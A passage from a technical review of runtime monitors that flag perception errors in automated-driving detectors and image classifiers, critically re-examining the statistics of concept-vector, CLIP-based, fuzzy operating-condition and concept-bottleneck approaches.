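The apparently large gap between the designs may be due to only a few pedestrians. The test images contain just 416 such pedestrians, so missing one gives a miss rate of 0.24%. An average below that is possible only if the detector missed nobody at one or more thresholds and the program replaced the zero with a small number, since zero has no logarithm. One such threshold can pull the whole average down.

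The concept-vector design and an ordinary body-part branch performed almost equally on computer-generated images with 2,083 clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground. At one ghost per ten images, the concept vectors reduced the foreground misses from 2.26% to 2.06%, or by about four people. At one false positive of any kind per image, the ordinary branch missed fewer. With one of the two feature extractors tested, the concept vectors improved all four log-average miss rates, but with the other, three of the four became slightly worse. Feifel's conclusion that the concept vectors improve all these rates therefore holds for only one of the extractors.

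### Results on real images

The 2023 paper has the more informative comparison because it includes an experiment, left out of the thesis, in which the concept-vector design was also trained on real images. The table gives the log-average miss rate on CityPersons, a collection of real street scenes, for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. It also gives the intersection over union of the predicted and true body-part maps, averaged over the four parts and the background. The hourglass is an optional block of extra layers.

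| Detector | Trained on real images: miss rate | Overlap | Trained on synthetic images: miss rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 9.6% | – | 39.6% | – |
| Ordinary body-part branch | 9.0% | 73.4% | 36.4% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary branch with hourglass | 10.8% | 70.8% | 35.6% | 48.5% |
| Concept vectors | 14.2% | 59.8% | 41.0% | 58.5% |
| Concept vectors with hourglass | 13.3% | 46.1% | 34.0% | 62.1% |

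With real training images, the concept vectors raised the detector's miss rate to 14.2%, from 9.0% with an ordinary body-part branch. The concept "head" failed to locate heads, with an overlap of 0.0, while torso, arm and leg scored between 64% and 70%. This would matter for the rule about discarding boxes, because a pedestrian's head may be all that is visible behind a parked car. Feifel and colleagues do not explain the failure.

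When the researchers trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones, the concept vectors gave much better body-part maps than the ordinary branch, with or without the hourglass. The boxes improved only with the hourglass, by 1.6 percentage points. The thesis confirms the advantage for body parts in clearly visible foreground pedestrians, where the overlap on real images rose from 48% to 60%. This is the best evidence for the design, since new surroundings are a common triggering condition and a body-part map that fails in them would be useless for a monitor.

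Feifel and colleagues then adapted the network to real images without labelling them by hand. A frozen copy of the network labels the images, and a second copy learns from the high-confidence labels. Together with stronger variation of the training images, this reduced the miss rate from 34.0% to 23.0%, but training on labelled real images achieved 9.0%.

Boxes that the frozen copy scores above 0.6 count as pedestrians, those between 0.1 and 0.6 are ignored, and anything below 0.1 counts as background. If the frozen copy completely misses a certain kind of pedestrian, the second copy therefore learns to miss that kind too, which is a drawback for safety.

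### Evidence from inside the network

Feifel also wants to support a safety case with what the thesis calls assurance metrics, which measure how well the network's features separate the body parts. One of them compares a, the distance from a body part's features to its own concept vector, with b, the distance from the background to that vector:

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A value near 1 means the two are far apart. With median distances, the average over the four parts rose from 0.52 for the ordinary branch to 0.85 for concept vectors. A stricter version, which compares nearly the largest a with nearly the smallest b, gave 0.91. The stricter value cannot, by definition, exceed the median one, so one of the calculations is probably wrong.

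Even the median result mostly shows that the training worked, because the training directly rewards small distances to the right vector and large distances to the wrong one. It doesn't show that a better-separated network misses fewer pedestrians, and in the 2023 results on real images, the design built for separation missed more people.

Using a statistical test, Feifel also finds that correctly recognised body parts lie significantly closer to their concept vectors than the background does. The selection nearly guarantees this result, because the network recognises a position as an arm only if it lies within the critical distance of the arm vector. The test therefore compares random background with positions that were chosen for being close.

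Another experiment changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the synthetic images. The separation measure hardly changed, except that its stricter version fell by 0.11 when the hue changed. Feifel does not report how many pedestrians the detector missed under these changes. Keser and colleagues' experience with corrupted images suggests that this would be worth measuring.

As a next step that would bring the design closer to a monitor, Feifel's thesis suggests joining the recognised heads, torsos, arms and legs into whole people and matching these people to the predicted boxes. A group of body parts without a box would then point to a missed pedestrian.

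## Reading a classifier's concepts through a vision-language model

The monitors for traffic signs and pedestrians needed people to label concepts first, as symbols on a sign, skeletons or body parts. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this labelling by taking its concepts from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images with captions. It uses these concepts to analyse a separate image classifier. An engineer can add a concept by writing a few captions for it.

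The classifier was a ResNet18, a fairly small and very common image network. It sorted photographs from the RIVAL10 dataset into ten classes: truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, equine, deer, frog and bird. It classified 96.73% of about 5,000 test images correctly and made 163 errors.

### A linear map from the classifier to CLIP

ResNet18 has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, and the final layer computes the ten class scores from this list. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each of them also produces a list of 512 numbers. CLIP's training pulls the lists for a picture and its caption towards each other, so a program can measure how well a phrase fits an image. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

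cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a|·|b|).

The classifier's 512 numbers mean nothing in CLIP's space. The researchers therefore fitted a linear map with a constant term,

r(z) = M·z + d,

where z is the classifier's list, M is a 512 × 512 matrix and d is another list of 512 numbers. They chose M and d so that, for the training images, r(z) came as close as possible to the list CLIP computes for the same image. This step needs images but no labels. On the test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's lists.

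To get a direction for "metallic", the researchers ran captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" through CLIP's text encoder and averaged the embeddings. An image's concept score is the cosine similarity between this average and r(z). At runtime, the monitor needs only the map and the stored concept directions, so it does not run CLIP.

The method comes from *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024), which used the same classifier and dataset. Mangal and colleagues wanted to prove properties of the classifier, for example that when the label is "truck", "metallic" scores higher than "ears" for every list of numbers within a given range. Hu and colleagues used the same comparisons to find errors.

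### 324 comparisons

The basic unit is a comparison such as "metallic more than ears", which is 1 if it holds for an image and 0 if not. RIVAL10 has 18 concepts, so each image has a table of 18 × 18 = 324 comparisons. Comparisons do not require a threshold for when a concept counts as present.

Eighteen of the table's cells compare a concept with itself and are always 0. The other 306 form 153 mirrored pairs, in which one cell determines the other, so the table for one image only ranks the 18 concepts. The ranking does not show how strong the top concept is, so even an image in which nothing is recognisable gets a complete table.

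Averaging the tables of many images gives what the researchers call a semantic heatmap, in which each cell holds the share of images for which the comparison is true. For trucks, six concepts are relevant (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve are not, so 72 comparisons should hold. Most of these comparisons held in most of the 474 truck images that the classifier labelled correctly. The exceptions were "metallic more than tail" and some comparisons with "text", a concept that the classifier's encoder seems to represent poorly.

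The concept lists also limit which classes the tables can distinguish. All three concepts relevant to cars (wheels, metallic and rectangular) are relevant to trucks as well, and the only relevant concept for frogs is "wet".

### Errors in the encoder and in the final layer

To repair the classifier, an engineer needs to know which part failed. Hu and colleagues used CLIP as a reference to find this out. The method works only where CLIP itself is right, as it was for 145 of the 163 errors. For each of these images, they got a second label by passing the classifier's list through the map and choosing the class whose caption fitted best.

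They attributed 61 errors to the encoder because this second label was wrong, which suggested that the list no longer described the object. They attributed 84 errors to the final layer because the second label was right, so the encoder had evidently captured the object.

The researchers tested the method by randomising some of the classifier's weights to damage it. When they damaged weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the final layer. When they damaged the final layer, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the final layer. It therefore identified the damaged part in more than 90% of cases. It did much worse when they damaged only one late block of the encoder, attributing 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the final layer.

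The map may also be at fault. Mangal and colleagues show a ship that CLIP recognises directly but that is labelled "frog" when CLIP's captions are matched to the classifier's mapped list. They take this as evidence that the map does not align the two models perfectly, whereas Hu and colleagues would count the same pattern as an encoder error. Either explanation is possible, because the ship may have been missing from the classifier's list or lost in the mapping.

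Final-layer errors are harder to see in the concept tables because the concept scores come from the encoder's output, before the final layer runs. A truck that the final layer mislabels can therefore still have a truck's concept scores. For truck images, the summary table for encoder errors differed from the table for correct labels by an average of 0.115 per cell, compared with 0.077 for final-layer errors. Ten of the relevant comparisons differed by 0.25 to 0.45 for encoder errors, while only two differed by more than 0.2 for final-layer errors.

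These averages come from 8 encoder errors and 14 final-layer errors. Averages over fewer images vary more, so chance alone would make the average difference about 1.3 times as large for 8 images as for 14. The observed ratio is 1.5, so the contrast between the averages is weak evidence.

### From two tables to an alarm

For each output label, the monitor stores one summary table from images the classifier labelled correctly and another from images it labelled wrongly. It sets each cell to 1 if the comparison held in at least 60% of the images, and to 0 otherwise. When a new image arrives, the monitor computes its table and measures the overlap with each stored table as the intersection over union of the cells that are 1. It raises an alarm if the overlap is larger with the table from wrongly labelled images.

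Here is an invented example with three concepts. The classifier outputs "truck", and the image ranks "metallic" above "ears" and "ears" above "wheels".

| Comparison | New image | Right behaviour | Wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallic more than wheels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Metallic more than ears | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels more than ears | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ears more than wheels | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The overlap is higher with the wrong-behaviour table (2/3 = 0.67) than with the right-behaviour table (2/4 = 0.5), so the monitor raises an alarm. An engineer can see that "ears more than wheels" decided the result.

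Hu and colleagues first tested the monitor on images they had altered to mislead the classifier, with changes too small for people to notice. One standard attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and about 93% of the resulting errors were encoder errors. The monitor caught 67.8% of these altered images and passed 79.2% of the unaltered ones. For two other attacks, it caught 68.3% and 74.0% of the altered images and passed about 95% of the unaltered ones. In each case, the stored tables came from the same attack as the test images, so these figures do not measure how well the monitor detects attacks that engineers have not anticipated.

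### Detection of ordinary misclassifications

Errors on unaltered photographs are more relevant to functional insufficiencies. For these errors, the researchers built the tables from 75% of the test images and tested the monitor on the rest, about 1,250 images with about 41 errors.

The paper's results contradict each other. The introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both manipulated and misclassified images. In the results table, the monitor catches between 50% and 100% of the errors in every class, but the "total" row gives 16.3% of errors caught and 95.1% of correct outputs passed. The total for errors caught should be a weighted average of the class figures, so it cannot be below 50%.

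The researchers explain that the classifier makes few errors, so the wrong-behaviour tables are imprecise, which lowers the total. About 122 errors are spread over ten labels, so each of these tables is based on roughly a dozen images. This could explain a poor result, but not why the total is lower than the figure for every class. In the columns for manipulated images, the total is always within about one percentage point of the class average, so the researchers must have calculated the last column differently. They may have used one pair of tables for all ten classes together, but they do not say so.

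For judging the alarms, the discrepancy turns out to matter little. The counts below are estimates from the published rates.

| | Average of the class rows | Total row | Constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor recall | 74% (30 of 41) | 16% (7 of 41) | 100% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 28% (336 of 1,209) | 5% (59 of 1,209) | 100% |
| Monitor precision | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

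Under either interpretation, roughly one alarm in ten corresponds to a real error. At this base rate, even a monitor that flagged 80% of the errors and only 20% of the correct outputs would have a precision of only 12%.

The results also vary widely by class. For equines, the monitor caught half the errors but rejected 92% of the correct outputs, which is worse than raising alarms at random. For ships, it caught half the errors and rejected 57% of the correct outputs. The detection rates are simple fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, which suggests that each class had only a handful of errors and that a single image could move a rate by 20 points or more. The 80% for trucks and 75% for dogs, which the researchers single out as high, may each come from four or five images.

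Hu and colleagues do not compare the monitor with the classifier's own confidence, but their figures allow a comparison with CLIP. Suppose a monitor ran CLIP on every image and raised an alarm whenever CLIP's label differed from the classifier's. It would catch at least the 145 classifier errors (89%) where CLIP's label is correct. CLIP's accuracy of 98.79% implies that it mislabels about 60 images. The classifier also mislabels 18 of these, so the monitor would raise about 42 false alarms and have a precision of at least 78%. The researchers reject this option because they consider CLIP too heavy to run during operation. A vehicle that could run it might instead use CLIP's label directly, since it is wrong far less often than the classifier's.

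The paper does not test a variant that needs less computation. The monitor could pass the classifier's list through the map, choose the best-fitting class caption, and compare this label with the classifier's output. By definition, the two labels differ for all 84 final-layer errors, which are just over half of the 163 errors. These errors are hard to spot among images of the same true class, but at runtime their concepts should contradict the output label. Encoder errors are harder to detect because their concepts may fit the wrong label. The paper does not report how often the two labels differ when the classifier is right, so this variant's false alarm rate is unknown.

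### The SemaLens proposal

In November 2025, two of the researchers and a colleague at NASA's Ames Research Center proposed a larger set of tools in *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025). Its perception component, SemaLens, would use diffusion models to generate test images from text descriptions. It would also use vision-language models to measure which conditions a test set covers, trace errors to the encoder or final layer, and monitor image sequences during operation. A companion tool, REACT, would use language models to turn requirements written in English into formal logic.

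In the paper's example, an experimental NASA rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. REACT turns this requirement into a formula with two conditions, "on path" and "cone encounter". For every camera image, the monitor runs CLIP and treats a condition as true if the image's similarity to the condition's captions exceeds 0.4. In the example sequence, the requirement holds from the third image onwards.

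This monitor runs CLIP itself on each image, using the same version that was judged too heavy for operation in the case study. The requirement is also awkward for an alarm because it sets no deadline for the rover to reach the cone, so the monitor cannot tell a stuck rover from one that has not arrived yet. Mavridou and colleagues describe their work as a research idea, report no error rates, and do not justify the value 0.4.

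*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* addresses the threshold problem for a similar monitor. The monitor's conditions use reference images instead of captions, such as pictures of a robot gripper that is not holding an object, and engineers calibrate the threshold on separate data. In one example, the distance to the nearest reference image rises over four frames from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last value exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the condition fails in that frame, when the gripper has grasped the object. The experiments involve robots, not road traffic.

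### Later tests, including road images

Studies in 2026 extended the case study in several ways, but none of those described below applies its runtime monitor to driving or aviation images.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, tested whether concepts affect the label, which the comparison tables cannot show. Using RIVAL10 and satellite photographs, they removed chosen concepts from a network's internal representation and checked whether the output changed. Within a group of images, such as correctly labelled deer, a handful of concept combinations usually accounted for every image they examined, but many combinations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations.

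Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, object that the tables become too large for tasks with many classes, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of concepts. A table for 1,000 concepts would need a million cells. CAFD instead stores one number per concept, the share of training images with that concept on which the classifier fails. It combines these numbers with the classifier's confidence and the labels of similar training images to choose images for testing before release. Among 500 images chosen from the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, CAFD found about 405 distinct causes of failure, and the best confidence measure found about 380. The gain is modest, and the comparison does not show how much of it comes from the concepts.

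In aviation, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a different method to interpret features. The researchers displayed the image patches that most strongly activated selected internal features and found that some features responded to runway threshold markings, tarmac edges or the horizon. A reviewer can inspect these patches, but a person has to look at them to name each feature.

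The most direct evidence on road images concerns CLIP itself. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) scored 2,000 road photographs by their similarity to six hazard phrases, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". An image counted as hazardous if its closest match was a hazard phrase. Richards then corrupted the images in seven ways at five strengths.

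| Corruption | Verdict changed | From hazard to harmless | From harmless to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Part of the image covered | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Average of all seven | 14.4% | 9.6% | 4.8% |

Richards had no labels for real hazards, so these figures count changed verdicts rather than errors. They still matter for a monitor because most of the changes would remove a warning. The reason given for a warning was less stable than the warning itself. Under motion blur, the best-fitting hazard phrase stayed the same in only 30.6% of images, so an engineer might read "road debris" where the clear image gave "a cyclist in the lane".

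*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng, 2026) describes a related problem in street scenes, where corruption that only slightly lowers the usual accuracy scores for pixel labelling can still make vision-language models' safety decisions inconsistent. Hu and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in their version of CLIP, whose accuracy fell to 14.8% when they changed the images' brightness. A monitor that relies on CLIP can therefore fail under the same lighting that misleads the classifier.

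## A monitor that reads weather, light and scene instead of objects

The earlier monitors use concepts that describe an object in the image, such as a leg, a red border or a metallic surface. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) instead receives only the conditions under which the camera took the image, such as weather, time of day and brightness, and uses them to predict whether the detector will miss an object.

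### Groups around a typical image

Eight values describe each image. Three are labels for weather, scene (such as city street or highway) and time of day. Three are numbers for brightness, contrast and clearness, and two are yes-or-no values for blur and low contrast.

The program learns from images for which the researchers know whether the detector missed something. It takes the images one at a time, updating a group's average if the image's conditions resemble those of that group and starting a new group otherwise. It merges or deletes groups that contribute little to the predictions. Each group's average, called its prototype, is a typical example that a person can look at.

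The membership of an image with conditions o in a group with prototype p is

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + |o − p|² / σ²),

where |o − p|² is the squared distance between the two lists of values and σ² is the average squared distance of the group's own members from the prototype. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ, and close to 0 far away. Like the fuzzy truth values in the body-part rule, it is a matter of degree. An older method, which *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) tries to improve, sorts conditions with a decision tree instead. There, slightly more rain can push an image across a border and change the estimate abruptly.

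Each group has one rule:

IF o is close to p, THEN φ = a₀ + a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + a₈o₈.

The program learns the weights a. A φ near 1 predicts a miss, and a φ near 0 predicts no miss. Fuzzy systems of this type usually average φ over all groups, weighted by membership.

Salvi and colleagues illustrate this with the prototype "clear, city street, daytime, contrast 0.67", for which the rule predicts no miss. They do not explain how they turn labels into numbers, so this example assumes that each differing label adds 1 to the squared distance and that σ² is 0.5. A clear daytime city image with a contrast of 0.47 then has a squared distance of 0.04 from the prototype and a membership of 1/(1 + 0.08), or 0.93. If the weather label changes from clear to snow, the squared distance rises to 1.04 and the membership falls to 0.32.

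Now suppose that a₀ is 0.8, the weight for contrast is −1 and all other weights are 0. The rule gives φ = 0.13 at the prototype but 0.6 at a contrast of 0.2. It therefore predicts a miss for an image with that contrast, even though the image still has a membership of 0.69. So the prediction for the prototype need not hold for the whole group.

### Ten groups and their error rates

The researchers used 10,000 driving images from the BDD100K collection. After discarding those with undefined labels, they had 6,127 images for learning and 2,626 for validation. They left the detector, YOLOv5x6, unchanged.

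The program found ten groups and predicted no miss for eight of their prototypes. The two unreliable prototypes were a very dark city street on a clear night and an overcast city street by day. A snowy city street by day was among the reliable ones. Overcast daylight is unlikely to be harder than snow, so the misses there may have had a cause that the eight values leave out, such as crowded scenes or partly hidden cars.

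A group's error rate is the share of its images with a miss. Salvi and colleagues assign an image to a group if its membership in that group is above zero, but their formula never gives a membership of zero, so taken literally every group would contain every image. The rates make sense only if each image belongs to only one group, presumably the nearest. They do not report the ten rates.

They do add a margin for sampling error. For an error rate γ measured on n images, it is

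z · √(γ(1 − γ)/n),

where z is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. The paper instead gives z as (100 + q)/200 for q% confidence, which is 0.975 at 95%. That is the probability at which one looks up the quantile, and using it as z would halve the margin. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, state the formula correctly.

In their case study, a detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Adding the 99% margin gives upper bounds of 6.7% and 11.0%, so the crowded scenes look worse only because there are so few of them. The formula is also unreliable for very rare errors. It gives a group with no observed errors a margin of zero, although 30 images without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

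### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Salvi and colleagues evaluate their monitor with the three measures from Guerin and colleagues, who compare the detector alone, the detector with a monitor, and a perfect detector. Each setup gets a safety score for how safely the situation develops after an output, and a mission score for how much of its task the vehicle completes.

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
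- Residual hazard is the safety score of a perfect detector minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Salvi and colleagues use the simple version with equal weights. Safety gain is then the share of images with a caught error, residual hazard is the share with an uncaught error, and the third measure is the share with a needless alarm. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the base rate of errors, and safety gain divided by the base rate is the monitor's recall.

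A monitor can look much worse when it is scored by accidents and driving time than when it is scored frame by frame. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, in 53 runs with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare. Their monitor stopped the car when image contrast fell too low or when bounding boxes appeared implausibly. Scored frame by frame, it had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, so it caught 76% of the errors. Scored by accidents and driving time, it had values of 0.075, 0.075 and 0.80. It prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time because any alarm ended the run.

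### Results under the permitted conditions

Salvi and colleagues tested only on the 87% of validation images taken under conditions they had judged reliable. They compared the fuzzy monitor with a random one and three standard classifiers. The table adds recall and precision, calculated from the published values.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Monitor recall | Monitor precision |
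|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 51% | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 39% | 47% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 47% | 48% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 7% | 40% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 4% | 55% |

Every row used the same detector and images, so safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same base rate in each, but the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47. The researchers most likely divided by different totals. The published shares correspond to whole numbers of images if the total is 2,626 (all validation images) for the fuzzy monitor and the decision tree, and 2,291 (the 87%) for naive Bayes and the neural network. With these totals, all four rows contain the same 1,088 images with a miss.

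If this inference is right, the detector missed at least one object in 47% of the images taken under supposedly reliable conditions. Many of these objects may have been small or distant. The fuzzy monitor raised 84 alarms, of which 46 were correct, and raised none for 1,042 images in which the detector missed an object. A random selection of 84 images would have included about 40 with a missed object, so the monitor's precision of 55% could be due to chance.

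The residual hazard was 0.397, so there were still plenty of errors to catch. This contradicts Salvi and colleagues' explanation that the safety gain was low because reliable conditions left little room for improvement.

The researchers also ran a test that counted only hazardous misses, meaning objects missed in a marked region ahead of the car. By the same conversion, there were 13 of these. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them and all 84 of its alarms were needless, so having no monitor would have left the same hazard without the needless alarms. The neural network caught 11 of the 13 but raised needless alarms on 77% of the images. The researchers conclude that the fuzzy monitor improves safety while keeping the detector available. The figures support only the claim about availability, and the detector stays available because the monitor rarely raises an alarm.

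Such weak results are not unusual. Ferreira, Guiochet and Arlat (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three other monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random one.

### One prediction for many images

Recall is low partly because of what the monitor reads. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart have practically the same weather, brightness and contrast, so the monitor makes the same prediction for both, yet the detector may find a pedestrian in one and miss the same person in the other. If the detector errs on 30% of the images taken under certain conditions, the monitor can raise an alarm on all of them, with a precision of 30%, or on none, with a recall of 0. It therefore can't single out one missed pedestrian on a clear day. Zimmermann and colleagues built their monitor to catch individual errors like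 this by comparing two networks' activations on each image. Dario and colleagues tested a monitor of permitted conditions for aircraft landings, and it also missed most errors.

Conditions change slowly, so a vehicle can respond to them before any particular object appears. In Tempe, a rule about dark city streets could not have located the pedestrian, but it could have justified a lower speed well before she came into view. The monitor also uses nothing from inside the detector and can keep learning from new records after engineers retrain the detector.

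However, the name of a condition is only a rough guide to its effect. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, degraded photographs in 17 ways and measured how a person detector's misses and false detections changed. Degradations from the same family, such as two kinds of blur, were hardly more alike in their effect than unrelated ones. Their monitor therefore uses the detector's activations on one image, rather than the name of the condition, to predict the detector's overall performance under the present conditions.

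Becker and colleagues used this prediction to adjust the detector's confidence threshold, which raised its average F1 from 0.641 to 0.660. A lookup table given the true name of the degradation did equally well, so correct names were sufficient in this test. The direct prediction was more accurate than a lookup for new combinations of degradations, but it doesn't give an engineer a readable reason such as "snow" or "night".

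### The assurance case

Salvi and colleagues turned the groups into a written specification of permitted operating conditions, in the format of the standard ISO 34503. (Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024) had earlier used a related method to find suitable conditions for a lane-change assistant.) The specification permits clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather, but not rain or fog, on city streets and highways at any time of day. It excludes the two unreliable groups by the exact values of their prototypes, for example a brightness of 111.2, a contrast of 3.284 and a clearness of 0.48 on overcast city streets by day. It gives no tolerance around these values, so an engineer would still have to choose one.

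The researchers then estimated the risk of hitting a stopped car under the permitted conditions, using a safety-case template from Salay and colleagues. The template splits the probability of a crash into factors that engineers can bound separately:

- The car meets one stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second it travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 0.0022 per frame.
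- The detector's miss rate under the permitted conditions, with a 99% margin, is 0.23185.
- Every miss leads to a crash, so the last factor is 1.

The product is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, which amounts to one crash for every 4.3 stopped cars, or one every 2.2 kilometres. Salvi and colleagues leave the acceptable limit to a safety expert, but no expert could accept a bound this high.

It is also unclear what the miss rate measures. Its formula counts hazardous misses, which occurred in about 0.6% of the validation images, but the label in the results table refers to all misses, which occurred in about 47%. The value of 23% matches neither, and with groups of several hundred images, the margin could not explain the difference.

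The assumption that a single missed frame causes a crash makes the bound far too pessimistic. In the scenario Salvi and colleagues adopt, the software keeps track of a car through several missed frames, and a crash takes 14 misses. Salay and colleagues included this in their calculation for a different, lidar-based detector and obtained a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. That figure may be far too optimistic, because it treats the misses as independent. As they acknowledge, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every frame. If the detector either detected a car in every frame or missed it in every frame, their bound would rise about 700-fold.

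Neither calculation depends on a monitor's alarms. But Salvi and colleagues' case requires the vehicle to stay within the permitted conditions, so an onboard system has to detect when it leaves them.

### Where the condition values come from

In the study, people had labelled the weather, scene and time of day. Salvi and colleagues assume that a separate component would monitor these conditions in operation, which they consider outside their scope. They cite earlier work in which Salvi and Weiß adapted a car's driving to changing weather, but only in simulation. In *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios*, Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026) write that concrete workflows for this kind of monitoring are still scarce.

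The monitor can get some values without a camera: a clock gives the time of day, a map gives the type of road, and a rain sensor detects rain. Recognising the rest from images is less reliable. In *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, a network trained to recognise weather and scene was right only about 50 to 60% of the time.

Newer vision-language models may do better, and they need no separate training for each condition. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 232 conditions and road features, including 12 types of weather. Each was represented by ten hand-picked images, mostly taken by day and chosen to show it clearly. The researchers measured only recall, so the results don't show how often a model would report snow on a dry road.

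A wrong value can suppress the alarm without any sign of the error in the explanation. In the worked example, labelling a snowy street as "clear" raises its membership in the clear-weather group from 0.32 to 0.93, so the rule for clear weather largely determines the prediction. An engineer who checks the explanation sees "clear, city street, daytime", which looks plausible. Labelling a clear street as snowy would cause needless handovers to the driver.

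The paper's sample record of a daytime highway may be mislabelled or miscopied, because its brightness, contrast and clearness are practically the same as those of the prototype for a dark city street at night. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor depends heavily on label quality. They did not test it with conditions that a vehicle had recognised for itself.

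## Whether concept outputs mean what their names say

Errors in concepts that a monitor computes itself can be harder to spot than errors in human labels. If a person has labelled a snowy street as "clear", anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. But a score called "leg" may be high whenever a leg is present even though it responds to something else, such as the outline of a whole person. Ordinary test images rarely reveal this because legs and people usually appear together. Researchers have therefore built experiments that separate a concept from other features its score might reflect.

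### Odd and even digits from two useless concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a bottleneck model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test images contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image, and a label computed from their true values would be right half the time. The researchers first trained the concept part without reference to the task, then trained the label part on the probabilities it produced. The label was right for 69% of the test images.

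The extra information came from the probabilities. The probability of the concept "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so two images that are clearly not a 4 can get different probabilities. This effect is called leakage, and the 0.5 threshold in the traffic-sign model was meant to prevent it.

Suppose the score for "construction site" is usually 0.02 on yield signs and 0.20 on "children crossing" signs, because the figures look slightly like a road worker. Both scores correctly indicate "no construction site". But if the label part receives the unrounded scores, it can learn that 0.20 means "children crossing". An engineer who reads the rounded concepts sees a white triangle with a red border and no symbol, which describes a yield sign. The explanation is misleading, and a monitor that compares the label with these concepts raises a false alarm.

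Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the test with meaningless concepts, each of which split the images along a random plane through the space of pixel values.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from 0/1 values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns is the effect of leakage. In the middle column, a hundred meaningless yes-or-no values were enough to get 78% of the labels right, so good label accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are relevant.

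### Independent, sequential and joint training

The amount of leakage depends partly on which of three methods engineers use to train a bottleneck model. In independent training, the label part h learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, h learns from the outputs of the concept part g, which is trained first. Joint training minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, so at λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network.

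*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) compared the schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays graded for arthritis. Each model received only one of ten medical concepts at a time. If a score carried no information beyond its concept, the model should predict the grade about as well as one that receives the concept's true value. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted grade, averaged here over the ten single-concept models, and the error with all ten concepts.

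| Training | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so most of the information it used had little to do with the concept's name. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that concepts may work as intended only with independent training. Sequential training appears to do little harm in this table, but Mahinpei and colleagues used it for the digits.

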